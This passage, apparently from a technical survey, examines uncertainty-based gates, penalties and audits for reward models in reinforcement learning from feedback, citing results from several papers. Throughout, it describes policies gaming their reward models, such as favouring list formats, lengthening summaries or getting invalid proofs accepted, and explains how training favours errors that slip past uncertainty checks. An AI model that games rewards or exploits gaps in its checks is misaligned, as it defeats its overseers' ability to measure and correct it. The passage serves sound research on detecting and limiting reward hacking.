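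*Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni and colleagues, 2022) reports totals for three design problems: building molecules that score high on two standard chemical measures, improving the electronic properties of existing molecules, and reducing the drag on an airplane wing by blowing or sucking air through its surface.

| Task | True evaluations | Reward-model scores | True evaluations per 100 scores |
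|---|---|---|---|
| Building molecules | 4,000 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Improving molecules | 4,000 | 25,000 | 16 |
| Wing drag | 3,000 | 9,000,000 | 0.03 |

Each drag simulation took two to three minutes, so running nine million of them one after another would have taken roughly 40 years. The totals leave out the labels for the first reward model, which covered 5,000 designs for the wing, but even with those included there were more than a thousand scores for every simulation.

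This method has no trigger rate to interpret, because the number of checks was the same whether the reward models were accurate or not. In the molecule-building task, three reward models were trained on different splits of the data, and every 500 episodes the 400 molecules on which they disagreed most were scored with the true reward. Choosing molecules by disagreement worked better than choosing them at random, and 400 was the smallest number that consistently performed as well as training on the true reward. For the wing, Eberhard and colleagues chose designs by predicted reward instead of uncertainty.

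Whether retraining helped depended on how far the policy could move from its starting point. A reward model that was never updated failed when the policy built molecules from nothing in 40 steps, and on one of the two measures the policy learned to exploit the model's errors. The fixed model did just as well as an updated one when the policy could make only five changes to an existing molecule. In the wing task, the reward model was retrained every 10,000 episodes, and drag fell sharply each time. The early drops were the largest, probably because retraining stopped the policy from exploiting an inaccurate reward model.

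Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, relabeled outputs only once. They trained a language model against the average score of three reward models with separate low-rank adapters and saved its outputs. They kept the half with the highest variance, and then the half of those with the most *influence*. An output has high influence if a training step on it would also reduce the loss on a set of good validation responses. GPT-4, standing in for human experts, rated the remaining 25% from 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues then retrained the reward models on these ratings and retrained the language model against the new reward models.

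With the smaller of two reward models, a larger judge scored the final policy's helpfulness at 0.83 on average. A policy whose reward models had learned from a random 25% scored 0.69, and one trained without any relabeling scored 0.62. In ablations, selecting by variance alone or by influence alone did worse than combining them. Because there was only one round of relabeling, there is no history of requests.

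Their rating conversion would be useful in any gated run. They mapped a rating of 3 to the 60th percentile of each reward model's own scores, a 4 to the 80th, and so on, then added a little noise. This put the new labels on the same scale as the old scores, so retraining is less likely to change the size of the scores and, with it, the dropout variance.

### Reading the trigger rate together with the audits

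Comparing the trigger rate with the error rate found in random audits narrows down the cause of a change.

| Trigger rate | Audited error rate | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | The reward model is learning to score the policy's current outputs | Continue, and consider retraining less often |
| Falling | Rising | The reward model is becoming overconfident, or its scores or dropout rate have shrunk | Compare the score spread on the reference set, lower the threshold and audit more |
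| Rising | Steady | The policy is producing unfamiliar outputs and the gate is catching them, or the scores have grown | Compare the score spread, then retrain if it is unchanged |
| Rising | Rising | The policy is changing faster than the reward model can follow | Retrain now, and return to an earlier policy if its true reward has fallen |
| Jumping after each retraining | Steady | The new reward model has a different score scale or amount of dropout variance | Normalize and refit the threshold |

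The second row needs care because a lower trigger rate can raise the audited error rate by itself. Suppose the gate checks 10% of outputs, and 3% of the rest have wrong scores. If the trigger rate falls to 4.2%, another 5.8% of outputs go unchecked. If 30% of those have wrong scores, the error rate among all unchecked outputs rises to 4.6%, even though the reward model is as accurate as before.

To rule this out, the developer can compute both error rates for the same share of outputs, for example the 90% with the lowest variance. The triggered checks supply the results for any outputs in that group that the gate sent for checking. A real rise from 3% to 4.6% is hard to detect with 300 audits before and 300 after, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the rise.

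## Handling uncertain outputs that cannot be checked

A gate will sometimes flag an output that nobody can check. The batch may have reached its cap on checks, the proof checker may have timed out, or no trusted evaluator may exist for that kind of output. The training algorithm can then lower the doubtful score, shrink the output's effect on the update, drop the output, or hold it until a check becomes possible.

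Suppose the reward model scores four answers to one prompt at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first answer is unusual and has high dropout variance. Different ways of handling that answer lead to very different GRPO advantages.

| Treatment of the unusual answer | Unusual answer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the score as it is | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Lower the score by 0.6 | −0.90 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
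| Multiply its advantage by 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Drop it from the group | – | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

Lowering the score does the most harm to exploration. If an unusual answer exploits a flaw in the reward model, the update rightly makes it less likely. If it uses a new and better method, training suppresses it before anyone finds out, and the policy will rarely produce another like it to check.

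Shrinking the advantage, as Pan and colleagues proposed to do with their intervals, keeps the direction of the update and reduces its size. A good unusual answer still becomes more likely, but more slowly. Dropping the answer means the update does not directly change its probability. But if every uncertain output is dropped, the policy learns only from outputs that resemble the reward model's training data, and it learns nothing from prompts on which every answer is uncertain.

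Delaying the decision leaves open the chance of getting a ground-truth result, but the policy changes in the meantime. If each of an answer's 1,000 tokens has become 0.2% less likely, the whole answer is only 14% as likely as when the policy generated it, so a late reward needs a large correction. It is usually simpler to use late results to retrain the reward model, because a proof checker's verdict stays valid when the policy changes.

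### Shrinking the update

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, shrink updates through the KL penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. For an output with reward $r$ and reward variance $\sigma^2$, the training objective is

$$r-\sigma^2\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. An output with four times the variance pays four times as much for the same increase in its probability.

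They trained GPT-2 against the average of ten reward models, each with 2 billion parameters, and used a larger reward model as the ground truth. Of the 80 policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty, 29% ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% under the variance-weighted penalty. The average true reward was about the same (0.31 and 0.34), so the method mainly made bad outcomes rarer. In six other pairings of policy and reward model, which used uncertainty ranges written by language models, the risk fell by 5 to 29 percentage points.

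However, the weighting also changes the average strength of the KL penalty. No run used a uniform penalty with the same average strength, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from treating uncertain outputs differently.

### Lowering the score

Most research on this problem lowers the score. With $k$ reward models, the two standard rules are

$$r_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{var}}=\bar r-\lambda s^2,$$

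where $\bar r$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the models' scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The worst-member rule protects against an overrated output as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. Neither rule helps when all the models share the error. A less expensive version, in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), takes the minimum over several linear heads on one shared network.

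Both rules also work on the scores from $T$ dropout passes, but adding passes makes the worst-score rule harsher even though the reward model is no less certain. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below it.

A worse problem with the variance rule is that dropout variance grows with the score. Output A in the earlier linear example had a score of 2.0 and a variance of 0.61, so with $\lambda=1$ its penalized score is 1.39. If every unit's contribution triples, the score rises to 6.0 and the variance to 5.5, so the penalized score falls to 0.5. The penalty can therefore make the policy prefer a mediocre output to an excellent one. A developer should plot penalized scores against raw scores before training and lower $\lambda$ if the curve turns down.

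A prompt's arbitrary offset is less harmful to a variance penalty than to a gate. In the linear example, the offset adds the same variance to every answer to the prompt, so all the penalties rise equally and the advantages don't change. This would not hold if the penalty used the standard deviation.

### One formula for the penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from a single problem. Let $p(r)$ be the distribution of rewards that the reward model considers possible for an output. An imaginary adversary replaces it with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$. The pessimistic reward is the result:

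$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

To solve it, define a distribution that shifts probability toward low rewards:

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Taking logarithms gives $r=-\beta\log\frac{Q^*(r)}{p(r)}-\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ turns the adversary's total into

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log Z.$$

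A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The minimum is therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation equals $e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, so

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can barely change the distribution, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest possible reward, which gives the worst-member rule.

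Suppose output A has a mean score of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and output B has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With $\beta=1$, A's pessimistic reward is $2.0-1.44/2=1.28$ and B's is $1.6-0.16/2=1.52$, so B ranks above A, as it does whenever $\beta$ is below 1.6. In a GRPO group of just these two, the update would then make B more likely and A less likely.

If the two distributions are accurate and independent, A still has a 62% probability of being the better output. The penalty is therefore justified only if the reward model tends to overrate uncertain outputs. Reinforcement learning makes this likely, because it moves the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

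Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which for a normal distribution is $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. It suits a developer who wants exploration and isn't worried about exploitation of the reward model. Using it as a training reward would push the policy further toward overrated outputs.

By default, the paper sets $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in the policy's training objective, though it notes that the two have distinct roles and need not be equal. This default can produce very large penalties. For example, a KL coefficient of 0.01 implies $\lambda=50$, which would give A a reward of −70. The paper reports no training runs, so choosing $\lambda$ from labeled outputs is safer.

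The normal formula can also fail when the scores fall into two clusters. Suppose eight of ten passes give a score of 2 and two give 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the exact formula gives 0.16, but the normal formula gives about −2.0, far below the lowest score. With $\beta=1$, the results are close, at 1.18 and 1.24 respectively. However, a single low score can determine the exact formula's result when $\beta$ is small.

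Uncertainty estimates from only a few dropout passes are noisy. This noise affects every reward if the estimate is used as a penalty, but matters mainly for outputs near the threshold if it is used as a gate.

### The first large test of ensemble penalties

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. This model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

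The experiments used two methods to optimize the policy's outputs. The first, best-of-$n$ sampling, generated up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The second was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which ran for 3,000 steps.

With best-of-$n$, the ensembles improved the final true score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Plain averaging achieved much of this gain but, unlike the two penalties, overoptimized with noisy labels.

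With PPO, the penalties alone only reduced overoptimization, but adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The table shows how often each method's outputs beat those from single reward models, with noisy labels and reward models of three sizes.

| Method | PPO, 7M | PPO, 44M | PPO, 1.3B | Best-of-$n$, 7M | Best-of-$n$, 44M | Best-of-$n$, 1.3B |
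|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of five | 50.8% | 60.2% | 56.2% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 72.3% |
| Worst member | 57.9% | 62.2% | 62.9% | 58.8% | 58.3% | 71.2% |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 59.0% | 63.0% | 63.1% | 61.3% | 58.2% | 73.8% |

The penalties added about 2 to 8 points over plain averaging under PPO, and −1 to 4 points under best-of-$n$. The standard deviations for PPO were about 3 points, so the differences at 44 million parameters could be due to chance. These figures are for separately trained models. Dropout passes all come from one trained network, so averaging them may help less.

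Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among five reward models during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among the models rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty ($\lambda=0.1$). The penalty kept the policy among outputs on which the models agreed. Coste and colleagues never retrained the reward models during a run and left open whether the gains would persist with retraining.

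### Learning a distribution of rewards

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, 2025) trained a single model, PURM, to output a mean reward and a standard deviation. It learns from ordinary comparisons by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible rewards. If the preferred response leads by two points, the predicted probability of the human's choice is 0.88 when the reward difference has no uncertainty, and about 0.78 when its standard deviation is 2. If the preferred response trails by two points, the same standard deviation raises the probability from 0.12 to about 0.22. Training raises the probability of the human's choice, so it narrows the distributions when the model ranks the responses correctly and widens them when it ranks them incorrectly.

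PURM doesn't use the standard deviation directly as its uncertainty. It measures how much an output's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent outputs. For two distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, whose means differ by $\delta$ and whose variances add up to $v$, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{BC}=e^{-\delta^2/(4v)}\,\sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2/v}.$$

The penalized reward is the mean minus 10 times the average overlap. The main test trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on a set of assistant prompts and used GPT-4o mini to compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The starting policy won 14.6% of these comparisons.

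| Reward | Highest win rate | Step of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Worst of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

All the ensemble rules delayed the peak, but only the worst-member rule raised it, and only slightly. The gains Coste and colleagues found for ensembles therefore don't carry over reliably to other settings. PURM did best, but it needed a suitable penalty weight. With a weight of zero, it performed about as well as a standard reward model, and with a weight of 50, the policy failed to explore or learn a stable strategy.

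The overlap measure gives almost no penalty to an output whose score is far above all the others, even if the score is badly wrong, which matters for overoptimization. This happens because overlap falls as the means move apart. If two distributions both have a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is 1 when the means are equal and 0.14 when they are four points apart. Penalizing the standard deviation instead led to worse policies in this experiment, but part of the benefit of using overlap may come from stretching the differences between scores.

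In a separate test, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, so it includes aleatoric uncertainty. This makes PURM's uncertainty a poor signal for deciding which outputs to send to human raters.

### Dividing by the uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action by a factor that grows with uncertainty:

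$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda\,(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of five value estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated human raters. The weights were $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$. The tests used grid worlds and two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and Walker2d. They did not include a language model or real human raters.

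In the largest grid, the goal was worth 10 points and three traps gave a misleading reward of 4 each. Over the last 100 training episodes, an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) entered traps 4,289.5 times on average and the new method 274 times, 93.6% less often. CQL, CPO and TRPO, which are more cautious algorithms, did no better than DQN. An ablation in the smallest grid supports acting on the uncertainty instead of only estimating it. Trap visits averaged 16.2 for the baseline, 13.5 when the agent estimated both uncertainties without discounting, 4 when it discounted by $\sigma_m$ alone, 9 with $\sigma_h$ alone, and about zero with both.

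The agent avoided traps, but in the smallest grid it seems to have wandered until time ran out instead of reaching the goal. The method's average true return there was −4.0, exactly the penalty for 40 steps at 0.1 points each, and episodes ended after 40 steps if the agent hadn't reached the goal. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the method's observed and true returns, but its observed return of 9.1 implies a gap of 13.1. The simulation was also favorable to the method, because one of the raters was far noisier at the traps than elsewhere.

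In Walker2d, the standard algorithms PPO and SAC reached returns of around 350, while the new method stayed near 110. Singha counts this as a success because a reference policy, trained to avoid jerky joint movements, scored 108. Very large values of $\lambda$ reduced exploration and final returns. Training with the ensemble took two to three times as much computation, and Singha suggests MC dropout as a possible replacement but doesn't test it.

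Dividing scores by a term that grows with uncertainty is risky with reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores can be negative. Doubling the denominator lowers a score of 4 to 2 but raises a score of −4 to −2. The policy would then increase its reward by making its bad answers more uncertain. Subtracting a penalty or shrinking the advantage instead of the score avoids this.

### Penalizing or checking

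Applying a penalty takes almost no computation once the uncertainty is available. Estimating the uncertainty takes several dropout passes or an ensemble, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that an ensemble needs extra memory and computation. A penalty also produces no new information. If 60 of 100 uncertain outputs are good, a strong penalty suppresses all 100. It also discourages the policy from producing similar outputs, so the reward model may never get the labels that would correct it. A ground-truth check can show that an uncertain output is good, and its result can improve the reward model's scores for similar outputs later.

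The cost rule of Kiyani and colleagues helps with the choice. In the earlier example, rewarding an incorrect output did as much harm as ten checks cost, and penalizing a correct one did as much as four. If $W$ is the probability that an unchecked output is correct, the average harm, measured in checks, is $4W$ from penalizing it and $10(1-W)$ from accepting it. These are equal when $W$ is about 0.71, so a developer who has run out of checks should penalize outputs below that probability and accept those above it.

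The same calculation shows where the few remaining checks are most useful. At $W=0.71$, either guess has an expected loss equivalent to about 2.9 checks, so using one check saves about 1.9. At $W=0.3$, penalizing has an expected loss of only 1.2, so a check saves 0.2. Outputs that are probably bad can therefore be penalized unchecked, and the checks should go to outputs for which either guess has a high expected loss.

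Penalizing is also better when the trusted evaluation would not settle the matter, as with the medical answer on which physicians split evenly. Checking is better when the task rewards new methods, because good, unusual outputs are then the most important to keep. For example, checking suits mathematical proofs because a proof checker gives a decisive result and a strange proof may be valid.

The two can work together in one run:

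1. Send outputs above the uncertainty threshold to the ground-truth check until the batch reaches its cap. Use each result without a penalty.
2. If too many outputs exceed the threshold, choose among them at random, with a known probability. Always checking the most uncertain ones would give them their true rewards and penalize outputs that are slightly less uncertain.
3. For the outputs left over, subtract the average amount by which the reward model overrated checked outputs with similar variance. If the checks show that it overrated them by 0.3 on average, the penalty is 0.3. If they show no overrating, there should be no penalty.
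4. Recompute the penalty after each retraining, because both the errors and the variances will have changed.

Setting the penalty from checked results removes the need to guess $\lambda$ and limits the harm to good outputs. It requires enough checks at each level of variance, and a few dozen give only a rough average.

A penalty also makes the trigger rate harder to interpret. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the variance penalty held disagreement nearly steady with no new labels. In a gated run, a penalty could keep the trigger rate low by steering the policy away from uncertain outputs, even if the reward model has learned nothing about them. To check whether the reward model has improved, the developer can save a set of uncertain outputs from early in the run and rescore them after each retraining. If their variance and errors haven't fallen, the policy is only avoiding them.

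## How a gate fails and how to detect it

Checks and penalties both depend on the uncertainty estimate, so neither helps when all the dropout passes give similar wrong scores. These confident errors are a gate's most serious failure, because they don't affect the trigger rate and training makes them more common. A gate can also waste checks on outputs where the result makes little difference, or replace a predicted reward with a worse one.

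### Errors that every pass shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for shared errors in ensembles far more varied than a set of dropout passes. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. From these they built ensembles of five, whose members differed either in pretraining or only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

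Both kinds of ensemble helped. When the largest reward models picked the best of many summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble. But policies trained against the pretraining ensembles still exploited them. A chat assistant put about half its answers in list format, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

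Eisenstein and colleagues think that ensemble members disagree mainly near the boundary between good and bad outputs. Far from the training data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers suggest that MC dropout may fail the same way, but they don't test this.

Dropout will probably do worse, because its passes all share one trained network. Dropout training also encourages the network to store the same information in many units. Suppose a linear head with a dropout rate of 0.1 gives list-formatted answers a bonus of 2 points. If a single unit supplies the bonus, the score varies across passes with a standard deviation of 0.67 from the bonus alone, which might trigger a check. If 100 units supply 0.02 points each, that standard deviation is only 0.07, although the answer is just as overrated.

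The evidence from ensembles is indirect because the reported exploitation occurred with ensembles that averaged their members' scores. Averaging ignores disagreement, so these results don't show how many of the exploiting outputs a variance threshold would have caught. Only three of the five policies trained on individual members reached the point where about half of their outputs were lists, so the members may have rewarded lists to different degrees.

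A developer can detect this kind of exploitation with very little computation by tracking simple statistics of the outputs, such as length, list format, copying and the use of numbers. If 8% of outputs are truly lists, the rate measured from a sample of 500 has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so a rise to 12% would stand out. Such a change shows which outputs to check, though it doesn't prove that they are bad.

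### Low variance on unfamiliar outputs

Tests outside reward modeling show that dropout variance can stay low where a model has no data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained small networks on points from a wavy curve with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout uncertainty intervals had roughly the same width everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, the dropout network made large errors inside an unsampled region, but its variance was no higher there.

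This conflicts with Gal and Ghahramani's Mauna Loa demonstration, where dropout uncertainty grew well past the end of the data. Both experiments used rectified linear units, so the type of unit doesn't explain the difference. Distance might, because the newer tests stayed much closer to the training data. Djupskås and colleagues used toy problems and say more experiments are needed before rejecting the method. When they combined dropout predictions from networks trained with different seeds, the uncertainty rose in the gap and beyond the data, as it should. A developer could do the same with a few reward models, but would have to train each one.

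*The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) gives an example closer to reward exploitation. A network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and then classified blends of the two. MC dropout gave high uncertainty to images halfway between a zero and a one, but low uncertainty to images that exaggerated the difference between the digits beyond either original. A Gaussian process gave those exaggerated images high uncertainty. A policy that exploits a reward model also tends to exaggerate whatever distinguished good answers from bad ones in the training data.

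Part of this problem comes from measuring uncertainty on probabilities. If three dropout passes give an answer raw scores of 6, 9 and 14, the standard deviation is 4.0. Converted to probabilities, all three scores are above 99.7% and the standard deviation is about 0.001. If a reward model predicts correct/incorrect verdicts, the developer should therefore also measure its variance on raw scores, but still has to test whether that ranks the errors better.

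In robotics, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) cites earlier work that found dropout overconfident on novel inputs. It uses five networks trained to predict collisions between a vehicle and a pedestrian, each run with 20 dropout masks. The average variance was 0.36 in familiar conditions and between 0.82 and 2.41 with noisy or missing sensor data. However, the variance did not rise significantly when the simulated pedestrians stopped cooperating to avoid collisions.

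Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations. Dropout may have been overconfident, or the new behavior may have been too familiar to the networks, because cooperative pedestrians also walk straight ahead when they are far away. They did not test dropout alone, so the study doesn't show how much it contributed to either result. The uncooperative pedestrians are probably the better comparison for a reward model, because an answer that exploits the model may consist of ordinary sentences, whereas missing sensor data is unlike a network's usual input.

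A second trigger based on distance can catch some outputs that dropout misses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes outputs whose features in the reward model are far from those of the starting policy's outputs. If $h$ is an output's feature vector, $v$ a reference vector, such as the average for the starting policy, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the starting policy's features, the distance is

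$$d=\sqrt{(h-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-v)}.$$

If one feature normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 and another with 0.1, a change of 1 gives a distance $d$ of 1 in the first feature and 10 in the second. A gate could send outputs with a large $d$ to the ground-truth check even if their dropout variance is low. The distance also rises for good outputs of a new kind, so it is safer to use as a trigger than as a penalty. It can't detect a strange output that the reward model represents in the same way as a familiar one.

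### How training selects the errors a gate misses

When an overrated output goes to the ground-truth check, it gets a low reward and the update makes it less likely. If a similar output has low variance, it skips the check, keeps its high predicted reward and becomes more likely. Training therefore favors bad outputs that score well and are not checked, even though the policy receives no information about the gate.

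In a simple model of policy training, each update multiplies the odds of a kind of output by about $e^{\eta\,\Delta A}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Delta A$ is that output's advantage minus the average advantage of other outputs. Suppose a confident error starts at 0.1% of the outputs the gate passes, and its odds grow by half at each step. Also suppose the developer audits 20 randomly chosen passed outputs per step.

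| Updates so far | Share of passed outputs with the error | Chance that the audits have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – |
| 5 | 0.8% | 23% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 89% |
| 15 | 30% | over 99.9% |

Finding one example doesn't mean anyone will recognize a pattern. If 3% of the audited outputs are wrong for other reasons, ten steps of audits also turn up about six unrelated errors. The chance of finding the new error at least three times in those ten steps is only 38%.

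The gate's performance on held-out outputs can also quickly become irrelevant. Suppose another kind of error starts at the same 0.1%, but the gate always catches it, so its odds fall by a third at each step. At first, the gate catches half of all errors of these two kinds. After ten steps, it catches about one in 3,000, because almost all the remaining errors are of the kind it misses. Meanwhile, the average reward may rise and the trigger rate may fall, as they would if the reward model were improving.

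Real policies won't follow such a regular curve, but the Lean experiment had the same problem, since its reward model accepted a growing share of invalid proofs as training went on.

Stronger evidence of this feedback comes from training without a separate reward model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) studied methods that reward a language model for its own confidence or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. With all of these methods, performance rose at first and then fell. Training strengthened the model's existing preferences, which helped only when its confident answers were mostly correct.

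*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traced the decline to wrong labels. The label for each math problem was the majority answer. The accuracy of these labels kept falling before performance collapsed, but training remained stable without the mislabeled problems. The source of the reward changed at every step in these runs. A reward model that stays fixed between retrainings can't drift in that way, but the policy can still learn to exploit it.

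Aiming some audits at high-scoring outputs can find a growing error sooner. If the error in the table always scores among the top 10% of passed outputs, auditing 20 outputs per step from that group gives a 93% chance of finding it within five steps, compared with 23% if the 20 are drawn from all passed outputs. Some audits should still sample from all passed outputs, to estimate the overall error rate and to find errors in lower-scoring outputs.

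After finding a confident error, the developer should check other outputs with the same trait and retrain the reward model on the results. A few labels may be enough, as when one demonstration of idle play corrected Bayesian REX's mistake in Seaquest. If the error has spread through the policy's outputs, returning to an earlier policy is safer. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because the gate would have to check nearly every output to catch those with very low variance.

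### Uncertain outputs that are not worth checking

An output can be very uncertain without being useful to check. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a correct label by how much it changes the advantages. If $A$ contains the advantages computed from the correct answer and $\tilde A$ those computed from the majority answer, their *corrective advantage gap* is

$$\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i-\tilde A_i)^2}.$$

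When five of eight answers to a problem agree, the share of dissenting votes is always three-eighths, but the value of a label varies greatly from case to case.

| What the correct answer reveals | Corrective advantage gap |
|---|---|
| The majority was right | 0 |
| All eight answers were wrong | 2.8 |
| Two of the other three answers were right | 5.3 |

In the last case, training on the majority answer would promote five wrong answers and suppress the two correct ones.

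The researchers call the general problem *reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards* (RLAVR). They trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, using correct answers for 20% of the problems and majority answers for most of the rest. The table gives average scores on six math benchmarks.

| How they chose the problems to label | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
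| None labeled | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| At random | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| By entropy of the answers | 22.53 | 31.54 | 36.88 |
| By probability of the responses | 22.23 | 32.74 | 36.15 |
| By true advantage gap | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All labeled | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

The two uncertainty rules, entropy and response probability, did about as well as random choice. Selecting by the true gap worked better for the two larger models, but computing the gap requires the correct answers. CARE, the paper's method, instead uses small classifiers to predict which majority answers are reliable and how large the gap is for the others. It discards unlabeled problems whose majority answers look unreliable, which helps explain why it outperformed selection by the true gap. The other methods also did better when they trained only on the labeled problems. In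 a gated run, excluding doubtful unchecked outputs from the update may therefore matter as much as choosing the right outputs to check.

Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, reported a more favorable result for uncertainty, but only when they selected data during training. They trained three models on 30% of two sets of math problems, chosen at random, by entropy, or by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns its own answer a low probability. When they chose the problems before training, neither rule reliably beat random choice. For Qwen2.5-7B on the harder set, accuracy was 70.8% with random choice, 71.0% with perplexity and 70.3% with entropy. When they selected from each batch during training, both rules beat random choice for all three models on both sets. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-7B on the harder set were 68.2%, 72.1% and 71.8%.

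This is encouraging for a gate, which also chooses from the policy's current outputs. But these experiments trained only on the selected problems and used the policy's uncertainty instead of a reward model's. The paper's *uncertainty consistency* measure compares a model's uncertainty with whether its answers are correct. It did better than perplexity in most tests, but the developer needs the correct answers to calculate it, so can't use it to decide which ones to pay for.

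Studies of active selection for preference labels also disagree. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that an active selection rule gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random choice and took about 20 times as long per update cycle. The rule first picked prompts with varied responses, then picked the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, so it was only partly a test of uncertainty. The rule did protect the weakest model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in accuracy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also favored pairs with large predicted differences and matched or beat datasets chosen without active selection, using as little as one-sixth of the labels. Active selection can therefore work, but this result doesn't show that the most uncertain comparisons are the best ones to label.

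It is more useful to rank outputs by how likely a check is to change the direction of the update. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the sign of a predicted advantage is its most important property, since it determines whether an output becomes more or less likely. The paper's method gives less weight to outputs whose advantage could change sign after a small change to the reward model.

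A dropout gate can use scores relative to the group average to estimate the risk of a wrong sign. Suppose one output has a relative score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and another has 0.1 with 0.4. A variance threshold is more likely to trigger a check on the first. But if the errors are normally distributed, the first has a 0.6% chance of having the wrong sign and the second has a 40% chance. If each possible mistake is weighted by its size, the second output's expected loss from a wrong sign is about 70 times the first's.

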